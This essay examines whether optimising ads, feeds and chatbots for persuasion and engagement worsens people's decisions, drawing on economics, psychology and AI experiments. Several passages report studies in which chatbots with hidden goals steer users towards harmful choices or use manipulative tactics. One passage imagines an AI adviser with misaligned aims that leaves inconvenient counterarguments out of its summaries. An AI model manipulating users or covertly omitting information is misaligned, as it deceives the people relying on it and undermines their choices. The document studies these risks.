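# Does optimising for persuasion and engagement undermine human decision-making?

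## What is optimised, and what deciding well means

Advertisers, political campaigns, social media platforms and AI chatbot developers optimise by producing variants of a message or design, measuring how people respond, and keeping or reinforcing whatever scores best. They usually measure persuasion (how far people change what they believe, want or do) or engagement (how much people use a product, counted in clicks, replies, watch time and return visits). Neither measures whether people go on to decide well. The worry is that stronger optimisation systematically outpaces people's capacity to judge, so that their decisions get worse as the messages and designs score higher.

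Optimising for persuasion and engagement takes different forms in advertising, politics and social media. Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the tool's language model on records of which past ads drew clicks. In politics, researchers had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk during election campaigns with a chatbot that backed one of the leading candidates. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that these conversations shifted preferences more than traditional video ads do. X, formerly Twitter, fills its "For You" feed by predicting what each user will do with each post, according to its published code (X, 2026).

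The chatbot case comes from an experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It gave 233 people an AI assistant to help with hypothetical financial or emotional dilemmas. Some of the assistants had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a harmful option. In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with a steering assistant and 13% with a neutral one. The researchers instructed those assistants to steer, so the result is evidence of how a steering chatbot can affect choices, but not of what optimisation adds.

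### The optimisation loop

The loop has four steps: make variants, measure the response to each, select the best, and start again from those. Its simplest form is the A/B test, in which a company splits its audience at random, shows version A to one half and version B to the other, and compares the responses. Because the split is random, a reliable difference in response comes from the version, not the audience. The method is limited to choosing among variants that somebody has already written.

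Training a language model on a reward removes that limit. Meta's advertisers had long run several human-written texts for the same ad, with the image, title and target audience held constant. Jiang and colleagues turned those records into pairs, marking the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) as the preferred one. From the pairs they trained a reward model, a second model that gives any ad text a score, r. In the standard form of such models, the probability that text a beats text b is

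P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73 to 27. The language model then wrote new ads, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. The quantity to maximise was the average of

reward − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length)

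where β and α are constants that set the size of each penalty. The team added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Other researchers have used reward models in a similar way to select persuasive political replies.

Meta's developers ran this loop only once, on past data, without feeding the new ads' results back in. They also trained the model on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. Advertisers want purchases, but these are too rare to give a clean signal, so the developers used clicks. Clicks are even further removed from whether buyers were glad of their purchases, which the training data did not record.

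In a feed, other users write the variants and the platform does the measuring and selecting. X's model estimates the probability that a given user will take each of fifteen actions on a post, among them liking it, replying, lingering on it, muting its author and reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

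Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. What the user does next goes into the history behind later predictions, which closes the loop.

The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. In the formula that Twitter released in 2023, a like apparently counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. On those two actions, a post that 10% of viewers would like and 0.1% would answer scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 27, or about 0.08. A post that only 2% would like but 1% would answer scores 0.28, so it ranks well above the first. Outsiders can seldom check the current weights. The code that X released in January 2026 appeared to omit them, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published* from Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute. Platforms also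 change them often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Writers on influence use "persuasion" in two senses. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, use it only for openly offering someone reasons or incentives and leaving the choice to them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, whether the means are good or bad. The broad sense is safer for interpreting experiments, because an experiment can show that a message changed people's beliefs or actions without showing how.

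Coercion removes a person's acceptable alternatives, as when a manager threatens to sack anyone who refuses to work late. The person under threat still understands the situation and decides what to do. Adverts, feeds and chatbots seldom influence people this way. Engagement is a measure of use, not a form of influence. Three hours in an app count the same whether someone stayed because it was useful or because its design wore down their resolve to stop.

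The accounts diverge on manipulation. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, which steers a decision without the person's awareness, usually by exploiting some weakness. El-Sayed and colleagues focus instead on the means, and call outputs manipulative when they exploit biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresent information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They call that degradation a process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, which is any bad result that follows. Honest argument can also cause outcome harm, as when sound advice about diet leads to an eating disorder.

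A true but frightening health warning poses some difficulty for both accounts. The pictures on cigarette packs work partly through fear and disgust, but Susser and colleagues point out that any smoker can tell why they are there and roughly how they work, so nothing is hidden and there is no manipulation. The definition in El-Sayed and colleagues gives the same answer for a different reason. They condemn fearmongering, which means exaggerating or inventing danger, and warning people about smoking requires neither. Suppose, though, that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the same pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. Susser and colleagues hold that the influence would then be hidden and the public would rightly feel manipulated, even though smokers' reasons for quitting would be just as good as before.

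A selective list of true facts is harder to judge. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who plans an evening of drinking that she herself thinks unwise. Her friends quietly post accurate articles on alcohol and weight gain where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though her decision improved by her own standards. By contrast, a campaign leaflet that lists only the party's successes, under the party's logo, makes its purpose clear but can still leave readers with a false picture. El-Sayed and colleagues include such cherry-picking among their mechanisms of persuasion because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. Judging such a list therefore requires knowing what it leaves out, which checking each statement will not reveal.

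For optimised systems, it is more workable to define manipulation by its means. Susser and colleagues require that someone intend to hide the influence, but a system that keeps whatever text draws clicks can settle on text that exploits a weakness without anyone at the company knowing. Manipulation is therefore best understood as influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it.

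Manipulative tactics do not necessarily make a model more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. The researchers gave the model a covert goal and, in some conversations, also told it to use manipulative tactics. In discussions of public policy, it used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies with that instruction and 8.8% without it. The instruction made no significant difference to how often the model changed people's beliefs.

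### Measuring the quality of a decision

Decision quality is how well a choice fits the facts and the chooser's own considered aims. Researchers can't observe this directly in experiments, so they rely on four partial measures.

The most straightforward measure is accuracy of belief, which can be tested by asking people factual questions after they have seen a message and comparing their answers with those of people who have not. This shows whether the message left them worse informed. It misses anything the questions don't cover, so a reader of the selective leaflet might score perfectly. People can also know the facts and still choose badly, or choose well despite a mistaken belief that happened not to matter.

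Choosing a dominated option is stronger evidence of a bad decision. An option is dominated if an available alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in some. For example, a fund is dominated by an otherwise identical one with a lower fee. Picking the dominated option is a mistake whatever the person's tastes. But most real choices involve trade-offs. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to choose between a sleeping aid that works fast but may cause grogginess and a slower one with few side effects. If a chatbot shifts that choice, this is evidence that it influenced people, but not that they decided better or worse. The harmful options in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues come closer to real errors, but the researchers themselves classed venting or self-blame as worse than dealing with the problem.

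Another test is to tell people how someone influenced them and see whether they regret or reverse their choice. This fits Susser and colleagues' account, in which people who discover a hidden influence realise they acted on someone else's reasons. But people can resent a trick that did them good, as the would-be drinker might, and others will defend a bad choice because they have already made it. The disclosure also influences people and can push them too far the other way. Asking people whether they were satisfied, without disclosing the influence, is no substitute. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional dilemmas, 86% of people paired with the plain steering assistant called it helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral one.

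The remaining measure compares people's behaviour with their reflective preference, meaning what they would choose if they were informed and had thought about it. It suits feeds and apps, where someone may keep scrolling on impulse and later wish they had stopped. Researchers have to infer the reflective preference from surveys or from choices made in advance, and people may describe the person they would like to be. The measure fails completely when persuasion has changed the reflective preference itself, because people's behaviour then matches it.

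### The claim in three parts

The charge that optimisation undermines decision-making contains three separate claims:

1. Optimisation increases influence: tested and selected messages or designs move people more than untested ones.
2. Influence worsens decisions: people whom the message or design moved choose worse than they otherwise would have.
3. The damage grows with optimisation: the harder the optimiser works, the worse people decide.

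Optimisation can increase influence without increasing harm, even when that influence harms some people. Suppose a crude advert sways 5 people in 100, all into a worse purchase, while a better-tested one sways 10, of whom 3 buy worse and 7 buy better. Influence has doubled, but the number of people harmed has fallen from 5 to 3. To show that harm grows with optimisation, a study has to measure decision quality at two or more strengths of optimisation, and the growth has to recur across products and settings to count as systematic.

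Few experiments vary how strongly a system is optimised and also measure how well people decide. Jiang and colleagues compared a model trained on clicks with one trained only to imitate good ads, which is a fair test of whether optimisation increases influence, but they did not record what buyers thought of their purchases. Sabour and colleagues did record the quality of choices, but they varied the assistants' tactics rather than the strength of any optimisation. Assistants equipped with established psychological tactics led people to harmful options no more often than assistants given only a hidden goal.

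### Reading the size of an effect

Most of the evidence is reported in percentage points or standard deviations. The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues gives an example in percentage points. It included participants who initially disagreed with the side of a policy question that the material supported. Of those who talked with a model that had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, 232 out of 508 (46%) changed sides. Of those who read a set of cards instead, 174 out of 553 (31%) did. The effect is the difference of about 14 percentage points. Because the cards were also one-sided, this is the effect of the conversation beyond that of a selective list, not the full effect of hearing the case.

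The same result can sound much larger as a relative change, because 46% is nearly 50% higher than 31%. The gap between relative and absolute figures is much wider for rare events. The ad model that Jiang and colleagues trained raised click-through rates by 6.7% in relative terms, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views, or 0.2 percentage points. An advertiser would value those two extra clicks per thousand views, but almost no one who saw the ads would notice a difference.

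Points can also refer to an average on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. Simon cites a large British study in which talking to a chatbot moved political attitudes by around 10 such points. Everyone may have shifted a little, or a few people a lot, so this doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

A standard deviation (SD) measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers can compare results from different scales by dividing differences by the SD. In the health conversations that Akbulut and colleagues ran, people rated the chatbot's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 2.71 when the chatbot was not instructed to manipulate and 3.16 when it was, with an SD of about 1.4 in both groups. The difference of 0.45 is about 0.3 SD. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to above roughly 62% of it.

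## The case that optimisation outpaces human judgement

The argument that stronger optimisation makes people decide worse has four premises:

1. Optimisers keep improving, because more data, computing power and trials help them find messages and designs that score higher.
2. The attention that people can give to messages, and their capacity to check them, stay roughly fixed.
3. Some responses are cheaper to win by exploiting a weakness than by giving good reasons.
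4. Companies and campaigns that refuse to exploit a weakness lose customers, users or votes to those that do.

If all four hold, optimisers will find more and more weaknesses, competitors will copy the methods that work, and people will get no better at resisting them. Decisions will then get worse even if nobody wants them to.

### Better optimisers and limited attention

For most of the twentieth century, advertisers could rarely tell which of their adverts worked. The internet let them record what each user viewed, searched for and clicked. In *Empires of the Mind*, a chapter of his book *Stand out of our Light*, former Google employee James Williams describes how this measurement spread from adverts to entire products. Analytics software reported clicks and time on site for whole websites, and those figures became the usual test of a good design. Companies could then optimise everything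 a user saw, and each visit gave them more data.

In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2010) argues more broadly that he expects technological progress to produce a growing number of things that people like too much. He defines technological progress as making things do more of what people want. This is good when people also want to want the thing, as with more efficient solar cells, but the same process turned opium into heroin. His evidence is a list of examples, including processed food, online games and Facebook, and he does not measure how many people each one harms. He also grants that most people can live with alcohol.

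*Economics of Information Overload* (Conversable Economist, 2015) quotes at length a 1971 essay in which Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, explained why attention becomes scarce as information grows. Information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, much as his neighbours' pair of rabbits, once they bred, would leave less lettuce. Recipients also bear most of the cost of information. The time people spend reading a newspaper is worth much more than its price, and Simon's friends were alarmed when he had them work this out.

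This gives senders an advantage. Someone can invent a plausible statistic in seconds, while a reader may need ten minutes to check it, which is enough time for the sender to produce many more. Williams adds that speed matters more than quantity. In the video game Tetris, players stack falling blocks, and the supply of blocks is endless from the start. Players lose because the blocks fall faster and faster until they can no longer control where each one goes.

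Herbert Simon himself was fairly optimistic. He said people had always met fast talkers whose arguments they couldn't answer on the spot, and they usually found the flaw the next day. His father had taught him never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. A rule like this protects people without requiring extra attention, so scarce attention alone doesn't show that they will decide badly. The argument that optimisation outpaces human judgement also requires that such rules develop too slowly.

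Graham argues that addictive products now arrive faster than societies can adapt to them. Societies eventually develop customs that protect them from such products, but with cigarettes this took about 100 years, and new products now appear much faster. One case is weak support for a general claim about speed, and in this case society did adapt. Williams, in *Extracts from Stand Out of Our Light*, goes further and warns that digital technologies could undermine people's capacity for reflection and self-control. If so, human judgement would be getting weaker while optimisers got stronger. In the book he illustrates the danger with his own schooldays, when he failed a calculus test after playing too much Tetris on his calculator. This shows how a distraction can take hold of one person, but not that people in general are losing self-control.

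### How competition rewards exploitation

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competitive markets routinely exploit people's weaknesses. Strether (2015), in *Angling for Dollars*, quotes their definition of "phishing" as getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interests and not their own. In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof traced the argument to conversations some 25 years earlier with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who told him that psychology starts from the idea that humans are machines prone to error. Economics starts from equilibrium, the idea that someone will take any available profit. Akerlof and Shiller combined these ideas to argue that, because people's errors are a source of profit, someone will exploit them.

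Akerlof and Shiller explain equilibrium by comparing it to a supermarket checkout. Shoppers join the shortest queue, so the queues end up about the same length. Similarly, businesspeople enter whichever trade offers unusual profits, until those profits disappear. Some profits come from serving customers well and others from customers' mistakes, and investors looking for the best return will pursue both. Their first example is Cinnabon, a chain that sells cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping malls, where the smell reaches people as they walk past. In a passage that Kling quotes in *Phools and Their Money*, they write that if Cinnabon hadn't done this, "sooner or later someone else" would have had a similar idea.

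Suppose a hotel room costs £80 a night to provide, and competing hotels all charge £80. One hotel adds a £20 "flexible arrival" option to its booking page. The option is worthless, costs the hotel nothing and is ticked by default. Half the guests don't notice it, so the hotel earns an extra £10 per booking on average. It can then cut its advertised price to £70 and still break even. Hotels that charge £80 without the option lose bookings until they copy the page or close. Once all the remaining hotels have copied it, none makes an unusual profit, but guests who miss the box pay £90 while those who spot it pay £70.

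No hotelier has to intend harm. The first might have found the design through an A/B test, and the rest might have copied it because it filled rooms. Honest hotels can't easily win guests by exposing the trick, because a guest who learns about the box can untick it and pay £70 elsewhere. Half the guests now choose badly, paying £20 more than they needed to for the same room, and in effect they fund the other half's discount. Yet the average guest still pays £80, because competition has returned the extra revenue as lower prices.

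Akerlof's real example is the credit rating agencies, which grade how safe an investment is. He told the IMF that companies seeking ratings had once wanted accurate ones and did not go elsewhere if a rating was low. As finance became more competitive, an agency that gave low ratings lost business. Investors still relied on the ratings, so the agencies could overrate mortgage-backed securities until the crash of 2008. Kling objects that competition was only part of the cause. He argues that many of the banks that created these securities also kept them, which suggests that they had deceived themselves. He also points out that regulators had given the agencies their central role.

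Kling mainly objects that Akerlof and Shiller have no objective way to tell manipulating customers from giving them what they want. They appeal to decisions that "no one could possibly want", and distinguish people's real wants from the "monkey-on-the-shoulder" tastes that tempt them. This is close to the distinction between reflective preference and impulse, but it doesn't show which of the two led a given customer to buy a cinnamon roll. Kling observes that most people walk past Cinnabon without buying anything. He also argues that competition, social norms and regulation usually let decent firms survive, and that their book offers no way to predict which markets will be the exceptions.

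The hotel example suggests that exploitation should last longest where customers discover their mistake late or never, because they can't punish a seller for something they haven't noticed. A bad restaurant soon loses its regulars, but someone who picks the wrong mortgage may never find out. Kling himself accepts that most borrowers lack the knowledge to choose the best mortgage and that sellers can exploit them.

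In *Empires of the Mind*, Williams applies similar reasoning to attention. He argues that so many products compete for people's time that designers have to favour users' impulses over their intentions. One technique is the variable reward, in which refreshing a feed only sometimes brings up something interesting, much as a slot machine pays out unpredictably. Williams accepts that persuasive design can also help people, as when governments make healthy or prudent choices easier. He blames the incentive to keep people scrolling whether or not they are glad of it later.

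### Whether created wants are a person's own

Sellers can also change what people want, which makes it harder to say that anyone decided badly. In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that producers in rich societies increasingly create the wants they then satisfy. They do this directly through advertising and indirectly when people see what their neighbours have bought and want it too. Galbraith noted that a hungry man doesn't need an advert to tell him to eat. If advertising has to create a want, the want can't be very urgent, so satisfying it may leave people no better off than before.

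Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1961 essay, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (DiLorenzo, 2025), that people do learn most of their wants from others, but that this doesn't make the wants unimportant. He thought that probably only the desires for food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy them, yet it would be absurd to conclude that literature has little value. Hayek's point defeats any attempt to judge wants only by their origin. Someone who learned from a teacher to enjoy Jane Austen can still endorse that taste after any amount of informed reflection.

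Hayek also argued that no single producer can determine what people want. Each competes with many others, and with the example of friends and neighbours, and the customer still chooses among the offers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could determine wants. His argument therefore depends on how many influences a person has and how independent they are. An algorithmic feed that selects most of what someone reads comes closer to determining their wants than a single soap advert does, though it is still far from doing so.

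Competing influences also cancel out only where they push people towards different choices. Two car makers may largely offset each other's attempts to win the same buyer, but both encourage that buyer to want a new car. Rival apps compete for users, but all of them encourage people to spend more time on their phones. Many producers can therefore shift wants together even though none could do so alone. Whether the shift is harmful still depends on whether people would endorse the new want on reflection.

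### Chatbots and AI advisers

Chatbots make individual conversations cheap. Suppose a salesperson costs £20 an hour, spends half an hour with each customer and earns £50 on each sale. Each conversation costs £10, so one customer in five has to buy for the company to break even. If a chatbot can hold the same conversation for 10p, one in 500 is enough. The company can then profit from exploiting weaknesses that few people have, or that seldom lead to a sale. Spam email already works this way. Kling recalls the adverts for penis enlargement that filled inboxes in the 1990s, which annoyed almost everyone but presumably found enough buyers to be profitable.

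A chatbot can also adapt to each person, answer every objection immediately and carry on the next day without tiring. This weakens the defence Herbert Simon described, which is to go away and find the flaw in the argument later. But the customer can ask a different chatbot to look for the flaw. Easy access to chatbots therefore helps people check claims as well as persuade, which makes the premise that people's capacity to check claims stays fixed less secure.

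An AI adviser could influence people even without being especially persuasive. A minister might use one to summarise reports and compare options. If it were nearly always right, checking every answer would waste the time it saves, and colleagues who trusted their own advisers would get more done. If its aims differed from the minister's on one issue, it could leave the best counterargument out of a summary, and the minister would have no particular reason to look for it. The aims might differ because the developer trained it to promote something, someone tampered with its training, or training produced aims that nobody intended. People may not notice the difference. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, participants found assistants with a hidden harmful goal about as helpful as neutral ones.

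One objection is that human advisers have always had aims of their own, yet their power has stayed limited. Military advisers may exaggerate threats, and financial advisers may favour products that pay them commission. They influence the people they advise, sometimes badly, but can't make them believe just anything. Those people know roughly what each adviser stands to gain, hear from others who disagree and do much of the thinking themselves.

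This is a good reason to doubt that an AI adviser could talk people into anything. It is less reassuring about the minister, because human advisers are limited by their circumstances. A human adviser usually covers one field and serves a few people, while one AI model could advise thousands of officials on almost everything, and a minister who sought a second opinion might get it from the same model. Consulting several independent models would restore much of the protection if they didn't share the same bias. The danger also comes from relying on a capable adviser with the wrong aims, which can happen even if nobody has optimised it to persuade. Relying just as heavily on an adviser with the right aims would usually improve the minister's decisions.

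### The premise that matters most

The argument depends most on the premise that exploiting a weakness can be easier than giving good reasons. If accurate and relevant information were always the easiest way to win a response, stronger optimisation would help people to decide well. Optimisers would still improve, attention would still be scarce and competitors would still copy whatever worked, but these pressures would favour good information.

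In some cases, such as the pre-ticked box, exploitation is clearly easier than honest persuasion. But the damage grows with optimisation only if exploitation also accounts for much of what optimisers gain as they get stronger. One reason to expect this is that a mediocre product has only so many real advantages. Once its adverts have made the most of them, any further gain in sales has to come from exaggeration or pressure. However, tricks can also stop working as customers learn to spot them, and a better optimiser may get better at finding the true fact that matters to a particular buyer.

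The claim that optimisation systematically outpaces judgement would be false if, across many products, stronger optimisation kept winning more responses without leading people into more mistakes. These products would have to include some whose buyers are slow to discover a mistake, such as pensions and medical treatments, because exploitation should last longest there. Evidence that most people ignore most messages would not be enough to refute the claim, because spam can be profitable even when only a tiny fraction of recipients buy. However, a fraction that small would also limit the total harm.

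## The case that people are hard to manipulate

People have always dealt with speakers who wanted something from them, so on one view they should be good at deciding whom and what to believe. The argument that optimisation outpaces judgement instead treats people mainly as targets, with limited attention and weaknesses for an optimiser to find. If people are good at deciding what to believe, most attempts to mislead them will fail, however thoroughly tested, and the messages that succeed will tend to offer good reasons.

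### How listeners check what they hear

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce some effect in their listeners, and a falsehood may do that as well as the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them, and people would have evolved to stop listening. Yet people constantly rely on one another's word, which suggests that they sort good information from bad well enough to benefit on average.

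The evolutionary argument implies only that people benefit from communication on average. Someone who gains from ninety conversations with friends and loses from ten with salespeople can still benefit overall. The argument makes general gullibility unlikely, but it can't establish that people resist any particular kind of message.

Some of the checks concern the source. A reliable informant has to be both competent and well-meaning, and children prefer such informants by the age of three. Adults are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training, so motives and past accuracy are better guides. Other checks concern the content. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil, because you know that medical training takes many years. Sperber and colleagues think this check takes little effort, because understanding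 a statement already brings the relevant background beliefs to mind. Even a speaker you don't trust can offer an argument, which you can judge for yourself.

One well-known experiment seems to show that people believe what they are told by default. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted from the signal, people tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When a later experiment used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", people no longer accepted them automatically. This supports the view that people have a general capacity for vigilance, but it also implies that they check little when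 a claim seems unimportant to them.

### Why mass persuasion should be weak

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, has developed the idea furthest. *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) reviewed the experimental evidence and rejected the old view that people accept harmful messages out of undue deference. *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) describes "open vigilance", so called because checking information allows people to be open to it. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier said that chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to help them find something. Humans can accept far more information because they can reject the bad part of it.

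Mercier argues that people first compare a claim with what they already believe. If it doesn't fit, they keep their existing view unless they trust the source or find the argument convincing. When people estimate something like the length of the Nile and then see a stranger's guess, they move only about a third of the way towards it on average. If the two can talk, the better-informed person has more influence. Mercier also argues that exhaustion doesn't make people absorb whatever they hear. During the Korean War, Chinese and Korean captors starved and beat prisoners while making them study communism, and he says this attempt at indoctrination failed.

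A poster on an underground train gives passengers little reason to change their minds. They know nothing about the advertiser's competence, suspect its motives, and have no time for a long argument, so they can judge the message only by whether it fits what they already think. Mercier therefore expects mass persuasion to have small effects, and field studies of political campaigns mostly find small effects. But a small average effect is weak evidence that people are vigilant, because it could also mean that many of them never noticed the message.

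Mercier expects messages to have larger effects when they give good reasons or suit what people already want. His best example of the latter is bloodletting. Historians often attribute the practice to the authority of ancient physicians such as Galen, but Mercier says that about a third of the world's cultures have practised it, many without ever hearing of Galen. People found it natural to let something bad out of a sick body, and learned theories justified the practice afterwards. On this account the patients weren't gullible, but that doesn't make bloodletting a good decision. The example also suggests that an optimiser can more easily find customers who already hold a profitable false belief than change people's minds.

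If strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones do, chatbots should be especially persuasive when they argue for the truth. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) sets out this reasoning, but the result in its title complicates the prediction. A listener can often tell whether a conclusion follows from the facts a chatbot offers, but not whether the chatbot invented them.

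### The prosecutor and the judge

Vigilance is a theory about real, fallible people, whereas *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), an economics paper, models what an optimiser could do to someone who makes no mistakes. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must by law report the result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

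Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. An investigation that reveals the whole truth convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate test that flags every guilty defendant and also a share q of the innocent ones. The chance that a flagged defendant is guilty is then

P(guilty, given a flag) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

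The judge convicts if the chance that a flagged defendant is guilty is at least one half (the model assumes that she convicts when the odds are exactly even). The prosecutor therefore raises q until that chance falls to one half, at q = 3/7. Of every 100 defendants, the test now flags all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to win convictions.

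Her verdicts are correct for the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones whom the test clears, or 70 in all. She would also have got 70 right by acquitting everyone. The table includes a less carefully optimised test for comparison.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the whole truth | 30 | 100 |
| Clears 60 of the 70 innocent | 40 | 90 |
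| Clears 40 of the 70 innocent (the prosecutor's best) | 60 | 70 |

The fourth test is more strongly optimised than the third, and with it the judge reaches 20 fewer correct verdicts. So even a perfectly rational person can make worse decisions as the optimiser improves. But the judge can always ignore the test and acquit everyone, so evidence she understands can't leave her worse off on average than no evidence. The prosecutor has harmed her if the alternative was a fuller investigation, but not if it was no evidence at all.

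The floor protects only the judge's own aims. Thirty innocent people go to prison, which lowers her score no more than letting thirty guilty people go free would. A more demanding audience makes the optimiser supply better information. If the judge insisted on 90% certainty, the prosecutor would have to run a much better test, and he could get only about 33 convictions per 100, about 3 of them wrongful.

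The same reasoning applies to selling. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car dealer might tell some customers that a car isn't for them. This honesty makes the dealer credible to the others, ideally just credible enough that they are willing to buy. The dealer then gets the whole benefit of the information, while buyers are on average no better off than if they had stayed at home.

### How the judge loses her protection

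The floor depends on four assumptions: the judge knows how the prosecutor selected the evidence, she updates her beliefs correctly, her aims stay the same, and she can study everything without spending time or effort. If any of them fails, persuasion can leave her worse off than if the prosecutor had said nothing.

Suppose the prosecutor secretly retests the 40 innocent defendants whom his test cleared, and reports only the second result for anyone the retest flags. If the retest has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags about 17 more people. The judge sees only genuine results, but she believes each defendant was tested once, so she convicts 77 people and gets only 53 verdicts right. The original model rules out this selective reporting. Kamenica (2019) notes that the model gives the same outcomes if the sender may withhold findings, but only if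 he publicly chooses how much he will learn and can send only messages that the receiver can verify. Advertisers and campaigns seldom publish how many versions of a claim they tried.

Mistakes in reasoning can do even more damage. A judge might forget that most defendants are innocent and start from even odds. If a test flags all 30 guilty defendants and 60 of the 70 innocent ones, she would think each flagged defendant has a 54% chance of being guilty, when the true figure is 33%. She would convict all 90, and only 40 of her 100 verdicts would be right. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat systematic harm from persuasion as a sign that people are not fully rational. In their simple model of lobbying, an industry pays for either a fully revealing study or none. Real industry-funded studies often favour the industry, which suggests that the audience isn't fully rational, that lobbyists distort the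 results, or that the model leaves out some of what lobbyists want.

Persuasion may also change what the judge wants. If the prosecutor convinces her that freeing a guilty person is three times as bad as convicting an innocent one, she will convict anyone whose chance of guilt exceeds 25%. Since 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty, she will convict them all without any further evidence. That is a poor choice by her old standard but a good one by her new standard. The model gives no way to decide which standard should count, just as Galbraith and Hayek could not settle whether a want that advertising creates is a person's own.

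The remaining assumption is that the judge reads the whole report and loses nothing by doing so. She gains nothing from the prosecutor's best test, so any time she spends reading his report is wasted. She would do better to acquit everyone without reading it, but people often can't tell that a message is worthless until they have read it. If she reads only the result, she loses the protection of knowing how the test was designed. However, when that test flags a defendant, she is exactly undecided between convicting and acquitting, so even a little more evidence would improve her verdicts.

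### Objections and Mercier's replies

Human vigilance evolved for conversations with other people, often ones the listener would meet again. Sperber and colleagues accept that it is "not geared" to filtering information that spreads through a whole population, where even undeserved reputations can flourish. Optimised AI may weaken vigilance further. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts Mercier's argument for human speakers, because someone who speaks fluently and confidently risks their reputation if they are wrong. A model trained on what readers prefer can produce the same fluency and confidence without that risk, so people can no longer rely on those signs. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that a chatbot's cooperative tone may make people less vigilant. According to *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health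 Misinformation* (2026), AI text may also not prompt readers to question its source, while its imitation of scientific writing gets it past their checks on the content.

Mercier agrees that the modern environment is strange, but he told 80,000 Hours that it mostly makes people too stubborn. People who refuse vaccines have heard the case for them and rejected it. If fakes become common, he expects people to change their minds less and to rely on whoever vouches for a claim. Photographs have been easy to fake for decades, yet readers still believe those in a newspaper they trust. This is a good reply to the fear that AI will make people believe anything, but it gives less reason to think they will decide well, because someone who ignores good evidence about a vaccine also chooses badly.

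He also doubts that AI can get enough attention to matter, since a thousand extra articles change nothing if nobody reads them. He grants that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade more of his readers if he could answer each one's objections in person, but thinks people lack the time for such conversations. This argument works well for unread propaganda but less well for chatbots, which already have the attention of people who consult them for other reasons.

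Selective evidence is harder for people to catch. Mercier concedes that people often fail to notice when several friends are repeating a single source, and so count one opinion as many. He also accepts that a clever political book can mislead by reporting only the evidence on its side. He answers that readers eventually get feedback and that rival publications expose falsehoods. But a rival has to know what the book left out, and readers have to come across the correction. Feedback may also never come. Someone who chooses a bad mortgage, for example, may never find out that it was a bad choice.

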